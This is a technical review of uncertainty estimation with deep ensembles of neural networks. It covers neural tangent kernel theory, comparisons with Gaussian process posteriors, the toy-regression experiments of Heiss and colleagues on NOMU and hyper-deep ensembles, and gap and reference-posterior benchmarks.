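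An ensemble can be certain far from the data even under ideal conditions. Its variance is zero wherever the untrained outputs at the training inputs determine the untrained output at x. This happens in networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, when the networks have no bias terms. Multiplying the input to such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. A measurement at x₁ therefore fixes every member's prediction along the whole ray from the origin through x₁, including at 2x₁ and 100x₁, so the spread there is zero. Adding bias terms removes this exact agreement.

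Lee and colleagues also derived the mean and variance at any earlier moment in training. Disagreement at the training inputs fades at different speeds for different patterns. Suppose two training inputs are so close together that both kernels equal 1 at each of them and 0.99 between them. The members' disagreement about the average height of the two points fades 199 times as fast as their disagreement about the difference in height. When 1% of the disagreement about the average is left, 98% of the disagreement about the difference remains. The untrained members hardly disagreed about the difference, but the total spread at each point is still 7% of its starting value, not 1%. Bounds can therefore still be visible at closely spaced points when the training curve looks nearly flat.

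An infinite-width result has to be tested on real networks to see how well it describes them. Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between linearised and ordinary networks of practical size, including a wide residual network for images. But they also cite Chizat and colleagues' objection that networks in this regime may be too simple to represent realistic ones. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) still uses the formula as the theoretical basis for estimating an ensemble's uncertainty with a single model.

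Classifiers needed a separate argument because, with cross-entropy and ordinary labels, a network that already fits its data can always lower its loss by making its scores larger. Its weights therefore keep moving, and the linear approximation eventually breaks down. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that this breakdown is prevented either by penalising distance from the starting weights or by using training targets that give every class a positive probability. Instead of using a variance formula, they drew many untrained functions and solved an equation for the trained version of each. The resulting distribution closely matched that of networks they had trained separately.

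### Narrower than one posterior and wider than another

To say whether the ensemble's variance is too small, one has to choose a posterior to compare it with. An obvious choice is the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior covariance K. Lee and colleagues note that this is the result of exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network whose prior is the distribution of the starting weights. For one training point, the ensemble's variance exceeds this posterior variance by

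K(x₁, x₁) · (q(x) − p(x))², where p(x) = K(x, x₁) / K(x₁, x₁)

An ensemble of very wide networks is never narrower than the Gaussian process posterior with kernel K, because its variance equals the posterior's variance plus a squared term, which cannot be negative. The extra variance arises because gradient descent spreads its corrections according to the neural tangent kernel, Θ, whereas the correction that removes the most variance would follow K, the covariance of the networks' outputs at initialization.

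He et al. proved the same for any number of training points. They also proved that the ensemble's variance is never larger than that of a second posterior, whose prior covariance is Θ. If all three were plotted around the same prediction, the ensemble's bounds would lie outside the first posterior's and inside the second's. The claim that deep ensembles are provably overconfident holds only under the second prior.

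He and colleagues prefer Θ because it includes contributions from every layer, while K includes only the last layer's. A deep ensemble's average prediction equals the posterior mean under Θ but generally not under K, and the ensemble's spread matches neither Gaussian process. The matching mean is a reason to treat Θ as the natural reference, but it does not show that real-world functions resemble draws from that prior. He and colleagues concede that nobody can say in general when the wider bounds are better, because in practice every model is misspecified.

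The gap can be calculated for a very wide network with one layer of rectified linear units and no biases. If a training input and a test input have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, and the starting variance is scaled to 1, then K is 0.61 between the two inputs, while Θ is 0.94 between them and 2 at each. The ensemble's spread at the test input is 0.81, compared with posterior standard deviations of 0.79 under K and 1.25 under Θ. At a test input in the opposite direction, where the training point gives no information, the ensemble's spread and the posterior standard deviation under K are both 1, and the posterior standard deviation under Θ is 1.41.

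Most of the gap between the ensemble and the posterior under Θ is therefore an error of scale. In the opposite direction, a calibration factor of 1.41 makes them agree. At 60 degrees, it raises the ensemble's value to 1.14, 9% below the posterior's 1.25. Once c is set correctly, the theory predicts bounds in this example that are slightly too narrow near the data, but it does not predict near-certainty far away.

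### Finite width adds a second source of disagreement

At any finite width, the tangent kernel also varies from one random initialization to the next. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) separates this effect from that of the random starting function. It isolates the kernel's effect by subtracting each network's untrained output, so that all members' outputs effectively start at zero. It isolates the starting function's effect by giving all members the same average kernel and varying only the starting function. The full variance also contains terms for the interaction between the two.

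As width grows, the share from the starting function approaches the wide-network formula, while the kernel's share and the interaction terms shrink in proportion to 1/width. In tests on 100 images from standard collections, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the kernel's share and one of the interaction terms declined at the predicted rate, but both still contributed at fairly large widths. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, and an informal argument extends it to deeper ones.

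On a toy problem with data arranged in a star, the variance from the starting function varied with the distance to the data points, while the variance from the kernel varied with the angle to them. The kernel's contribution also depends on the measured outcomes. Making all outcomes ten times as large makes the spread from the kernel ten times as large but doesn't change the spread from the starting function. The conclusion that only the location of the data affects the uncertainty is therefore exact only at infinite width.

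Neither kernel variation nor function variation is better in every case. Kobayashi and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 photographs of everyday objects and animals from CIFAR-10, then used the spread to pick out images of other kinds. Their score was the chance that an unfamiliar image had a larger spread than a familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. For pictures of house numbers, linearised networks scored 0.57 with kernel variation alone and 0.51 with function variation alone. For pictures of scenes, they scored 0.69 with kernel variation and 0.76 with function variation. The ordinary ensemble, which has both, scored 0.53 on house numbers and 0.81 on scenes. In fully trained networks on handwritten digits, function variation alone did better than the ordinary ensemble on all three unfamiliar collections.

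In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random-feature models, which have a fixed random hidden layer and train only the output weights, starting from zero. When each model has more features than there are data points, the average of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide one. The ensemble's spread is therefore the typical distance between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. If a larger model would give the same answer, the members agree, even if that answer is wrong.

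Under one special assumption, this spread still has the shape of a Bayesian posterior. If the features behave like independent Gaussian draws, the variance at x is the Gaussian process's posterior variance times

‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

where ‖h‖ measures the size and roughness of the infinitely wide fit, D is the number of features per member and N is the number of data points. With six points and 200 features, the divisor is 193. With 400 features it is 393, so the spread is about 30% smaller although the data have not changed. A calibration factor could correct for that.

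Realistic features violate the assumption. When inputs have few dimensions, a ReLU unit's values at the training points may determine its weights, and therefore its value at every other input. In an experiment with six data points and 200 ReLU features per member, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble's variance differed substantially in shape from the posterior's, and no single value of c can remove that difference.

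Dern and colleagues' models have no random starting function, so their theorem describes only the part of the spread that Kobayashi and colleagues attribute to the kernel. Members of an ordinary deep ensemble also start from different functions, and the resulting disagreement remains at infinite width. However, Dern and colleagues cite evidence that their account extends to real networks. Abe and colleagues had found that the spread of image classifiers correlated strongly with the improvement expected from a larger network.

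### The scale of the starting weights

In the two-weight model, doubling s doubles the spread everywhere and leaves the average prediction unchanged. The training data contain no information about s, so s, and with it the width of the uncalibrated bounds, is set only by convention. Recording outcomes in centimetres instead of metres makes the average prediction a hundred times as large but doesn't change the spread. The width of the bounds relative to the outcomes therefore depends on how large the starting function is relative to the outcomes.

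For a wide network of rectified units without biases, larger starting weights again multiply the whole spread by a constant, so adjusting c can compensate. This is not generally true when the network has biases or curved activation functions. As He and colleagues note, the variances of the starting weights and biases help determine the tangent kernel, so changing them can change the shape of the bounds. At finite width, smaller starting weights also reduce the disagreement from the starting function while the disagreement from the kernel remains, so the kernel accounts for a larger share of the spread.

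The scale of the starting function also affects how accurate the average prediction is. A starting function that is large compared with the outcomes adds a large random error to each member's prediction away from the data. Averaging removes much of this error, so the average can be much more accurate than any one member even when the members disagree widely. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) reports a related effect in classifiers trained to give small outputs relative to the size of their weights and inputs. Averaging many of these networks reduced test error, as a Gaussian process model had predicted.

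### What five members can measure

All these formulas describe ensembles with infinitely many members. The spread of five members, σ̂, is a rough estimate and is too small on average. If the predictions at x are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ, 5σ̂²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The reported spread averages 0.84 times the true one, and 95% of values fall between 0.31 and 1.49 times it.

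Even members drawn from the exact posterior would give bounds that are too narrow. If the posterior at x is Gaussian, the average of five members plus or minus 1.96 times their spread contains the true value with a probability of only 82%, because five draws give only rough estimates of the posterior's mean and spread. A 95% bound needs 3.40 times the spread with five members and 2.20 times with 20.

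Five independently drawn members rarely have near-zero spread by chance. The probability that their reported spread at a given input is less than a tenth of the true spread is about 0.03%. With two members it is 11%, and the spread is exactly zero wherever their prediction curves cross. A hyper-deep ensemble may contain only two distinct networks if the selection ends early, so a point where its bounds narrow could be a crossing. With five independently drawn members, near-zero spread across a wide region probably has a cause other than chance.

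In the two-weight model, the members differ only in a₁ − a₂, so having few of them multiplies the spread by the same factor at every x, and c can correct this sampling error. With a flexible network, c cannot correct the error, because the error at one input may be nearly independent of the error at a distant one.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Deep ensembles were first presented as a non-Bayesian method, but others have since argued that they approximate Bayesian inference or even perform it exactly. Whether this is right affects what a user may conclude from the spread of the members' predictions, because disagreement between a few trained networks does not by itself have the definite meaning of a posterior standard deviation.

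The argument for interpreting deep ensembles as Bayesian starts from the posterior over a network's weights, which typically has many separate peaks. Many approximations explore the area around a single peak, while independently trained networks can reach several. Hoffmann and Elster use this to explain why deep ensembles often outperform Bayesian methods, even though they summarize each peak crudely with one point. On this view, covering several peaks matters more than describing any one of them accurately. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise associate the strongest uncertainty estimates with methods whose members reach different peaks.

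Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, show that a deep ensemble averages exactly over a posterior if the prior is learned from the data, a procedure called empirical Bayes. The learned prior is a mixture of point masses, so it gives zero probability to all but a few settings of the weights. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues think this justifies deep ensembles theoretically and explains their strong results.

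The case against interpreting the ensemble's spread as a Bayesian posterior rests on the wide-network formula. Lee and colleagues found that the distribution of fully trained wide networks is in general not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when K and Θ are multiples of each other. The two-weight model meets this condition, which is why its spread was exactly right, but ordinary nonlinear networks do not. Training only the last layer would also give an exact posterior, but the earlier layers would then learn nothing. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) repeats that the standard ensemble has no posterior interpretation in the wide-network limit. Dern and colleagues deny that the spread generally has either a Bayesian or a conventional frequentist meaning.

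These results are compatible because the papers define "Bayesian" differently. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that a suitable prior exists once the data are known. Lee and colleagues ask whether ordinary training produces the posterior of a model that one could have specified in advance. Plenk and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which wide classifiers are trained with a penalty for moving away from their starting weights. Each member is then the most probable function under a prior centred on its own untrained output. Because these priors differ, the members need not be draws from one posterior.

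The stricter meaning is the useful one for judging bounds, because a prior chosen after training can justify almost any spread. In the earlier two-weight ensemble, the members share a penalty and are therefore identical. A prior with all its mass on that one function makes the zero spread exactly Bayesian, but the true value at x = 3 could still be 3 or 9. The existence of such a prior is therefore not evidence that the bounds are wide enough.

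Every exact posterior has zero width at noise-free training points, whatever the prior. A hyper-deep ensemble with mixed penalties can have positive width at these points, which no prior would justify. For example, the member with λ = 2 predicts 0.5 where the outcome is known to be 1, and it makes up half of the ensemble. Data noise can't explain the gap, because the point is known to be noise-free. A deep ensemble trained to fit these points exactly has zero width there.

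## The toy-regression experiments that documented both failures

In theory, the members of a very wide deep ensemble agree exactly at noise-free training points if they are trained to the end without a weight penalty. Heiss and colleagues tested ordinary ensembles of five networks on curves simple enough to plot. Some of the bounds kept a nonzero width at training points, and some narrowed almost to zero where there was no data.

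### Eight exact measurements

The main experiment used ten functions of one input, including the Levy function, a standard test curve with several dips. Heiss and colleagues rescaled the inputs and outputs to run from −1 to 1 and made 500 runs for each function. In each run, they drew eight training points at random, trained each method on the exact function values at those points, and scored its bounds at 100 other points.

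Eight random points cover the interval unevenly. If they are drawn uniformly, the longest stretch without a point averages 0.63, almost a third of the interval, while the two closest points average 0.03 apart. Good bounds therefore have to widen in a long gap and narrow at two points that nearly coincide.

Besides the two kinds of ensemble, the experiment included a Gaussian process, Monte Carlo dropout and the paper's own method, NOMU. Monte Carlo dropout makes repeated predictions with one network, randomly switching off units each time, and uses the spread of those predictions as the uncertainty. NOMU's training loss pushes its uncertainty output towards zero at the training points and upwards elsewhere.

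There was no noise to estimate, so Heiss and colleagues changed the original deep ensemble recipe slightly, giving each member a single output and training it on squared error. This probably did not make the predictions worse. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two versions on a standard set of house prices, the typical error was 3.09 for five networks trained on squared error and 3.28 for five that also estimated the noise. Both figures varied between runs by much more than this difference.

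Heiss and colleagues' published code includes example settings for a related optimisation test. Each ensemble member has three hidden layers of 256, 1,024 and 512 units, so five members have about four million weights in total, roughly as many as NOMU. The deep ensemble's weight penalty is only 0.00000001, and training runs for 1,024 passes over the data. The code also includes the random seeds for the regression runs so that others can repeat them, which takes about 42 hours of computing per function on one machine.

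Each method's NLL is calculated with the calibration factor c that gave that method its best score on the test points, so the NLL comparison covers only the shape of the bounds.

### What the bounds looked like

The deep ensemble's bounds were wide in some regions and narrow in others for no clear reason in the data. Part of this variation is unavoidable with five members. If the correct uncertainty is the same at two distant inputs, and the members' predictions at each are independent Gaussian draws, one reported spread will be more than twice the other in 21% of cases and more than three times in 6%. Even members drawn from the exact posterior would produce this variation. With 20 members, a twofold difference would arise by chance in less than 1% of cases.

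The deep ensemble's bounds also sometimes failed to narrow at training points. When this happened, at least one member must have missed the point, because members that all fit a point exactly give the same prediction there, however few they are. Having too few members therefore cannot explain the failure. If the regression runs used settings like those in the example, unfinished training is a likelier cause than the penalty, which was probably too weak. The members' predictions take especially long to converge on the difference in height between two close neighbours, and a random draw of eight points usually contains such a pair.

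Hyper-deep ensembles gave more erratic bounds. The bounds were often wide at training points, where the correct width was zero, and had almost zero width in some gaps between those points. No choice of c can correct these errors, because they are in the shape of the bounds.

Monte Carlo dropout failed in a more regular way. Heiss and colleagues describe its bounds as a tube around the prediction that did not narrow at the data.

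### The average scores

Averaged over the ten functions, the scores in one dimension were as follows. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Area under the width–coverage curve | Lowest NLL |
|---|---|---|
| NOMU | 0.21 | −1.76 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.22 | −1.75 |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 2.04 | 0.59 |

The area is the mean width of the bounds, averaged over all levels of coverage from none to full. It is 11% of the functions' range of 2 for the deep ensemble, and more than the whole range for the hyper-deep ensemble. A method that predicts zero everywhere, with bounds of constant width, has an area of twice its average error. Because the functions stay between −1 and 1, that area cannot exceed 2. Hyper-deep ensembles therefore did worse on average than this method, which ignores the data, could do on any of the ten functions.

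The deep ensemble's NLL was 2.34 lower than the hyper-deep ensemble's, so it typically gave the true value about ten times the probability density that the hyper-deep ensemble did.

These averages do not show whether the hyper-deep bounds were moderately bad in most places or very bad in a few. Both scores worsen sharply when the spread is close to zero and the prediction is wrong. If the error is 0.05 and the spread is 0.1 at all 100 test points, reducing the spread to 0.0005 at just one of them nearly triples the area, from 0.10 to 0.30, and raises the lowest NLL by 2.9. One bad test point in a hundred can therefore worsen the scores by more than the difference between the two kinds of ensemble. The near-zero widths in the gaps probably caused much of the hyper-deep ensemble's poor result, even if they took up little of the interval.

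Bounds that are too wide raise the NLL far less than bounds that are too narrow. At a point where the spread should match the typical error, a spread ten times too large adds 1.8 to the NLL on average, while one ten times too small adds 47. Also, only a minority of test points lie close to a training point. So when a deep ensemble's bounds stay wide at a training point, the average NLL barely changes, although the mistake is easy to see on a plot.

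This asymmetry helps to explain why deep ensembles almost tied with NOMU despite the odd shapes of their bounds. The NLL also depends on prediction accuracy, which an ensemble may improve by averaging five networks. Even so, NOMU should have had an advantage near every training point, because its loss trains its bounds to narrow at the data, yet its average lead was only 0.01 in NLL. The failures of deep ensembles were therefore either fairly rare or penalized fairly lightly by these scores. Someone who needs the bounds to close at known points has more reason to worry about these failures than the averages suggest.

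Heiss and colleagues repeated the experiment with functions of two inputs, again with 500 runs per function. Their general conclusion about regression, which covers both versions, is that NOMU did at least as well as the established methods. This modest claim fits the one-dimensional averages, in which NOMU's lead over deep ensembles is tiny.

### A calibration factor ten times larger

Deep ensembles scored well partly because c could be chosen freely. Heiss and colleagues note that deep ensembles needed a c about ten times larger than the other methods did. At its best value, c makes the squared ratio of error to half-width average exactly 1. A tenth of that value, roughly what worked for the other methods, would raise the average to 100 and the deep ensemble's NLL by 47, from −1.75 to about 45.

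The small number of members explains some of the difference. If five members were independent draws from the exact posterior, the best c for the NLL would be 1.73, which leaves most of a factor of ten unexplained. The rest may come from the size of the members' random starting functions, which is not matched to the data. By contrast, a Gaussian process can fit its prior variance to the outcomes, and NOMU has a setting for its maximum uncertainty.

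The deep ensemble's bounds were far too narrow almost everywhere, which the average scores, by design, do not show. The error is in the bounds' scale, so a user with enough held-out data can correct it.

### Why hyper-deep ensembles did so much worse

Heiss and colleagues give two reasons for the hyper-deep result, one of which is the shortage of data. They trained the members on 80% of the eight points, which rounds down to six, and used the other two for the selection step.

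Training on six points instead of eight lengthens the longest stretch without data from 0.63 to 0.74 on average, which makes the prediction worse. It also means the members never train on two of the eight points where the finished bounds should close. Their disagreement at those two points is reasonable given what they learned, but wrong for an ensemble whose user knows all eight heights. The split therefore directly causes some of the excess width at training points.

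Two validation points are also too few to tell good networks from bad ones. If two networks have independent Gaussian errors and one typically errs by twice as much as the other, the worse network has the smaller squared error on two points in one comparison out of five. On 20 points, that would happen about once in 600 comparisons. A search compares many networks, which makes it more likely that a bad one will score well by chance.

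Their other reason is that the search varies regularisation, which mainly stops a network from fitting noise. When the outcomes are exact, the network should fit them exactly, so tuning a penalty gains little and a strong penalty does harm. This argument is not conclusive, because infinitely many curves pass through the same eight points and a penalty can favour the smoother ones. But two validation points could hardly show which degree of smoothness is best.

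The example settings in the code suggest why members might miss their own training points. Heiss and colleagues let the dropout rate of hyper-deep members range from 0.001 to 0.9. A rate of 0.9 switches off nine units in ten at every training step, which makes an exact fit difficult. For the weight penalty, the settings list a base value of 0.00000001 and a range from 0.001 to 1,000. If the range multiplies the base value, no penalty exceeds 0.00001, and heavy dropout is the more likely cause. If the range gives the penalties themselves, even the weakest is 100,000 times as strong as the deep ensemble's, and many members would be far too constrained to fit the data.

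### Retraining on all eight points

As a remedy for the split, Heiss and colleagues also tested a variant that uses the two validation points to select the settings, then retrains the selected networks on all the data. Its bounds narrowed better at the training points, as expected when every member has seen every point, but elsewhere they were more often too narrow.

Retraining therefore replaced bounds that were too wide with bounds that were too narrow. This may be because part of the original ensemble's width away from the data came from members that each fitted the data badly in a different way. The resulting differences between their predictions are a poor measure of model uncertainty, but they keep the spread above zero. When the members fit all eight points, this source of spread shrinks, and nothing in the method makes their predictions differ in the gaps between points.

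Retraining also weakens the link between the selection and the final ensemble. The selection rule picks networks whose errors cancel at the two held-back points, but those errors should largely disappear once the networks are retrained on data that includes the points. The retrained networks would then complement each other elsewhere only by chance. Wenzel and colleagues ran the selection step on images that the members had never trained on, so the errors it balanced were more like those on new data.

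### Five members or fewer

The selection rule may also have left some hyper-deep ensembles with fewer than five distinct networks. The pseudocode of Heiss and colleagues sets only an upper limit on the number of distinct networks, because the rule can repeat a network or stop early. They do not report how many distinct networks their ensembles had, so this is an inference.

With two validation points, one can plot each network as a dot whose coordinates are its errors at those points. A perfect network is at the origin. If the score is the squared error of the averaged prediction, the rule starts with the network whose dot is nearest the origin. Adding a second network moves the average to the midpoint between the two dots, which improves the score only if the midpoint is nearer the origin than the first dot. This is impossible when the second dot is at least three times as far from the origin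 as the first, whatever its direction.

If 50 candidates had independent Gaussian errors of equal variance, one network would be that far ahead of all the others 11% of the time. The rule would then return only that network, so the spread would be zero everywhere. With 20 validation points, this would practically never happen. Real candidates could do worse, because networks trained on the same six points tend to err in the same direction. A score that accounts for spread, such as the NLL of the whole ensemble, would make the rule less likely to select a single network.

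Ensembles with two or three distinct networks, however, explain the terrible averages better than a lone network does, and they fit the plots better. A lone network has zero spread, which would make the NLL infinite, but the reported average is finite. If the software sets a small minimum spread, then choosing c freely scales that minimum into bounds of constant width, which often score tolerably. With two networks, the spread falls to zero wherever their curves cross and remains large where one fits a training point and the other misses it.

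### Random functions and bounds of constant width

Ten hand-picked curves might suit one method by chance. Heiss and colleagues therefore also drew random functions from a neural network with Gaussian random weights, 200 for each number of inputs, which ranged from 1 to 20. Over many draws, the average NLL ranks estimators by how close they come to the exact posterior, so this test is more reliable than the ten curves.

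The same test included the trivial estimator, which took its prediction from NOMU and used bounds of constant width. In one dimension, it had a better average NLL than the deep ensemble, although the confidence intervals of the two averages overlapped slightly. The result seems damning for the deep ensemble, because constant bounds contain no information about where the data are.

But the two methods made different predictions, and this matters a good deal. The lowest NLL of a constant-width estimator depends on only one thing, the root-mean-square error of the prediction. Leaving out the usual constant, it is

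½ + ln(root-mean-square error)

If NOMU's error were two thirds of the deep ensemble's, the constant bounds would start with an advantage of 0.41 from the more accurate prediction alone. Constant bounds around the deep ensemble's own average would have been a cleaner comparison. If those had also won, the test would have shown that the ensemble's spread gave worse bounds than a constant width. The result shows only that NOMU's prediction with constant bounds can match a deep ensemble's prediction and spread together.

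The constant-width estimator tied for first place in the tests with 10 and 20 inputs for a different reason. Few test points in those tests lie near the training data. On the interval from −1 to 1, two random points are 0.67 apart on average, but 5% of pairs are less than 0.05 apart. In the 20-dimensional cube with the same side length, a typical pair is 3.6 apart, and 95% of pairs are between about 2.7 and 4.6 apart. The tests with one and two inputs are therefore better evidence about the two failures than the larger tests.

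### A measured series

Heiss and colleagues also used a real series of solar irradiance values, which record the strength of sunlight over time. The task was to interpolate across stretches missing from the training data. The series is irregular in a way the artificial curves are not, and a plot shows whether the bounds widen in the gaps.

The experiment on real measurements is weak evidence about the methods' relative merits because its scores come from a single run with one random seed. Starting the five ensemble members from different weights can easily double or halve their spread in a gap between training points. The main experiment averages out this variation over 500 runs per function, but with only one run, a small difference between two methods could reverse with another seed. Real measurements also contain some noise, so an uncertainty width slightly above zero at a training point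 is not clearly a mistake.

### Who ran the tests, and on what problems

Heiss and colleagues proposed a competitor to both ensembles, and they describe it as specialised to scarce data with negligible noise. They therefore ran these experiments in the setting where their method should perform best.

The average scores for deep ensembles are more credible because authors with an interest in beating the method reported that it came within 0.01 of their own on both measures. The descriptions of odd shapes deserve slightly more caution, because people who knew what they were looking for chose which plots to discuss. Less caution is needed about bounds that stay open at noise-free points, since these are wrong under any prior that can fit the data.

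The hyper-deep result is more open to dispute. Wenzel and colleagues tested their method on large image collections, with 100 trials in the random search. For regression with eight points, the method might have done better with cross-validation, in which every point takes a turn as validation data, than with a fixed split. Restricting the search to settings that let a network fit exact data might also have helped.

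Better choices would probably have reduced the gap, but it was very large, and retraining on all eight points did not fix the bounds. The data shortage would also remain, because a method that selects members by their errors needs points at which to measure those errors. All ten curves had eight training points in every run, so the experiment does not show how many a hyper-deep ensemble would need before its extra variety became an advantage.

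## Other controlled tests: data gaps, reference posteriors and network size

Heiss and colleagues tested both kinds of ensemble on problems that suited their own method. Other groups, with other aims, have also run tests in which they knew the right answer or varied one factor at a time. These other groups' main experiments used ordinary deep ensembles rather than hyper-deep ones, and none used noise-free regression data. The experiments can therefore show whether a deep ensemble is too certain away from its training data, but not whether its bounds narrow to zero width at points where the true value is known exactly.

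### Removing the middle of the data

Most regression benchmarks draw test points at random from the whole data set, so a typical test point has training points on all sides. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, designed a test that leaves a gap in the training data. They sorted each data set by one input variable, set the middle third aside for testing and trained on the outer two thirds. They repeated this for every input variable, so a data set with eight inputs has eight splits.

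A one-dimensional version of the test used data from a noisy sine wave, observed in two separate clusters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference sampling method, gave narrow bounds in the clusters and wider ones between them. Mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that needs less computation and gives each weight its own independent distribution, gave bounds of similar width in both places. Both methods used the same kind of network, so the variational approximation caused the failure to widen the bounds between the clusters.

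The earlier model with two weights shows how independence causes this. Every trained member's weights add up to 1, so a member with a larger w₁ has a smaller w₂. Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71s, where s is the standard deviation of the starting weights. If we kept these standard deviations but drew the two weights independently, the spread at the training point, x = 1, would be s instead of zero. A method with independent weights can reduce this spread only by making the weights more certain, which also narrows the bounds everywhere else. For one type of small network, Foong and colleagues proved that independent output weights can never give more uncertainty between two clusters than at both of them.

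A deep ensemble doesn't have this limitation, because each member is a complete set of weights that were trained together. Its bounds can therefore be wide in a gap, but they aren't guaranteed to be. Foong and colleagues tested single networks but not deep ensembles. On two of the data sets, energy and naval, the single networks' log-likelihood per test point was dozens or hundreds of units lower than that of the best method, which approximates the posterior around one trained network.

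An ensemble of such networks would do better only if its members disagreed in the gap. Suppose the average prediction is wrong by 2 and the estimated noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Without its constant term, the NLL at that point is 198 if the members agree and 7 if their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5. A spread of 0.5 is four times too small for an error of 2, but it still avoids an extremely high NLL, so a passable result on a gap split would not prove that the bounds were wide enough.

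Good results on random splits do not show that a method will do well on a gap test. Foong and colleagues note that mean-field inference had often beaten ensembles on random splits, yet it failed badly on the same two gap problems as the single networks.

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) describes a gap test with an exact reference posterior. The data came from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide Bayesian network, and lay in two clusters in five dimensions. The exact posterior was more uncertain between the clusters than at them, but mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout often showed the opposite pattern, so their bounds had the wrong shape. In theory, very wide deep ensembles should do better, because their variance is never below that of this kind of posterior if their starting weights follow its prior. This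 guarantee does not cover networks of ordinary width.

### Comparison with a sampled posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier. They ran three long chains on 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images and kept 720 samples in total. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes over the data in ordinary training. They compared the samples' averaged predictions with those of methods that need less computation, including a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

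One of their measures is the share of test images for which a method and the reference predict the same class. The other, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If the reference gives two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the ensemble gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the total variation is 0.1. The last row of the table compares one reference chain with the other two, which shows how much the reference varies between chains.

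| Method | Same class, ordinary images | Total variation, ordinary images | Same class, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Mean-field inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Langevin sampling | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| One reference chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |

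On ordinary images, the ensemble closes about two thirds of the gap between a single network and a reference chain, on either measure. On images corrupted by effects such as blur and noise, it closes only a little over half. Langevin sampling uses less computation and works by adding noise to ordinary training steps. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble beat it in total variation on ordinary images, but their own figures show the ensemble slightly behind.

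The ensemble was more confident than the sampled posterior, so its uncertainty was too low by that standard. But its average confidence on the test images was below its accuracy, so it was if anything slightly underconfident about their actual classes. The posterior was even more underconfident, and the ensemble was among the best-calibrated methods. If a posterior is underconfident, an ensemble can therefore be overconfident relative to it and still underconfident relative to the outcomes.

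There is even less reason to want an ensemble to match the reference posterior on corrupted images. The sampled posterior classified 70.9% of them correctly, about as many as a single network, while the deep ensemble got 77.0% right. The ensemble therefore differs from the posterior partly because its predictions are more accurate.

These experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that deep ensembles do well because they reach separate peaks of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation of predictions within single chains with the variation after pooling the chains. Pooling made little difference for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so they concluded that connected regions of the posterior contain very different functions, which would mean that networks can disagree without coming from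 separate peaks.

An ensemble leaves out the variation around each of its trained networks. In a toy problem in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the ensemble's mean and standard deviation had roughly the right pattern but clearly differed from those obtained by sampling. Making each member random, for instance with dropout, can add some of the missing variation. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports that such ensembles came closer to the posterior than regular deep ensembles did in a number of settings, on synthetic data and CIFAR images.

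A closer match to the posterior does not necessarily give better predictions. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares deep ensembles with ensembles whose members are approximate Bayesian networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, plain deep ensembles generally did as well or better on test data that resembled the training data. We can learn little from such tests about uncertainty in gaps in the training data, where variation around each network might matter more.

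### What a fixed kernel cannot reward

A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel makes a poor reference for an estimator that learns which inputs matter. Suppose we measure a function of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, without noise everywhere along the lines x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The values on the two lines are identical for every x₁, which suggests that x₂ has no effect. Under the fixed kernel exp(−d²), where d is the distance between two points, the measured values do not affect the posterior standard deviation, which is still 0.86 halfway between the lines, compared with 1 before any measurement.

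An ensemble that had learned to ignore the second input might report a spread of 0.1 there. Compared with the Gaussian process, its bounds would be more than eight times too narrow, even if its prediction were exactly right. They would also be too narrow if the function had a bump between the lines, which the measurements cannot rule out. The comparison therefore penalises an ensemble for learning to ignore an input, whether or not that input matters.

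The reference posterior of Izmailov and colleagues is less rigid because it comes from a finite-width network, which can learn features from the data. Another option is to generate data from random functions and score each method against the true function.

### One prediction or several together

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, generated their data in this way, using random networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units that assigned probabilities to two classes. They drew between 1 and 1,000 training points from each network, with three levels of randomness in the labels, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to each method's predictions. The exact posterior would get the best possible average score over many random networks, as in the random-function test of Heiss and colleagues.

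The Testbed also scores predictions for ten inputs jointly. Osband and colleagues explain why this matters with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. The predicted chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but the chance of heads on both of the next two tosses is 25% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. Joint predictions can therefore separate randomness in the outcomes from ignorance about the coin, which a single prediction cannot do.

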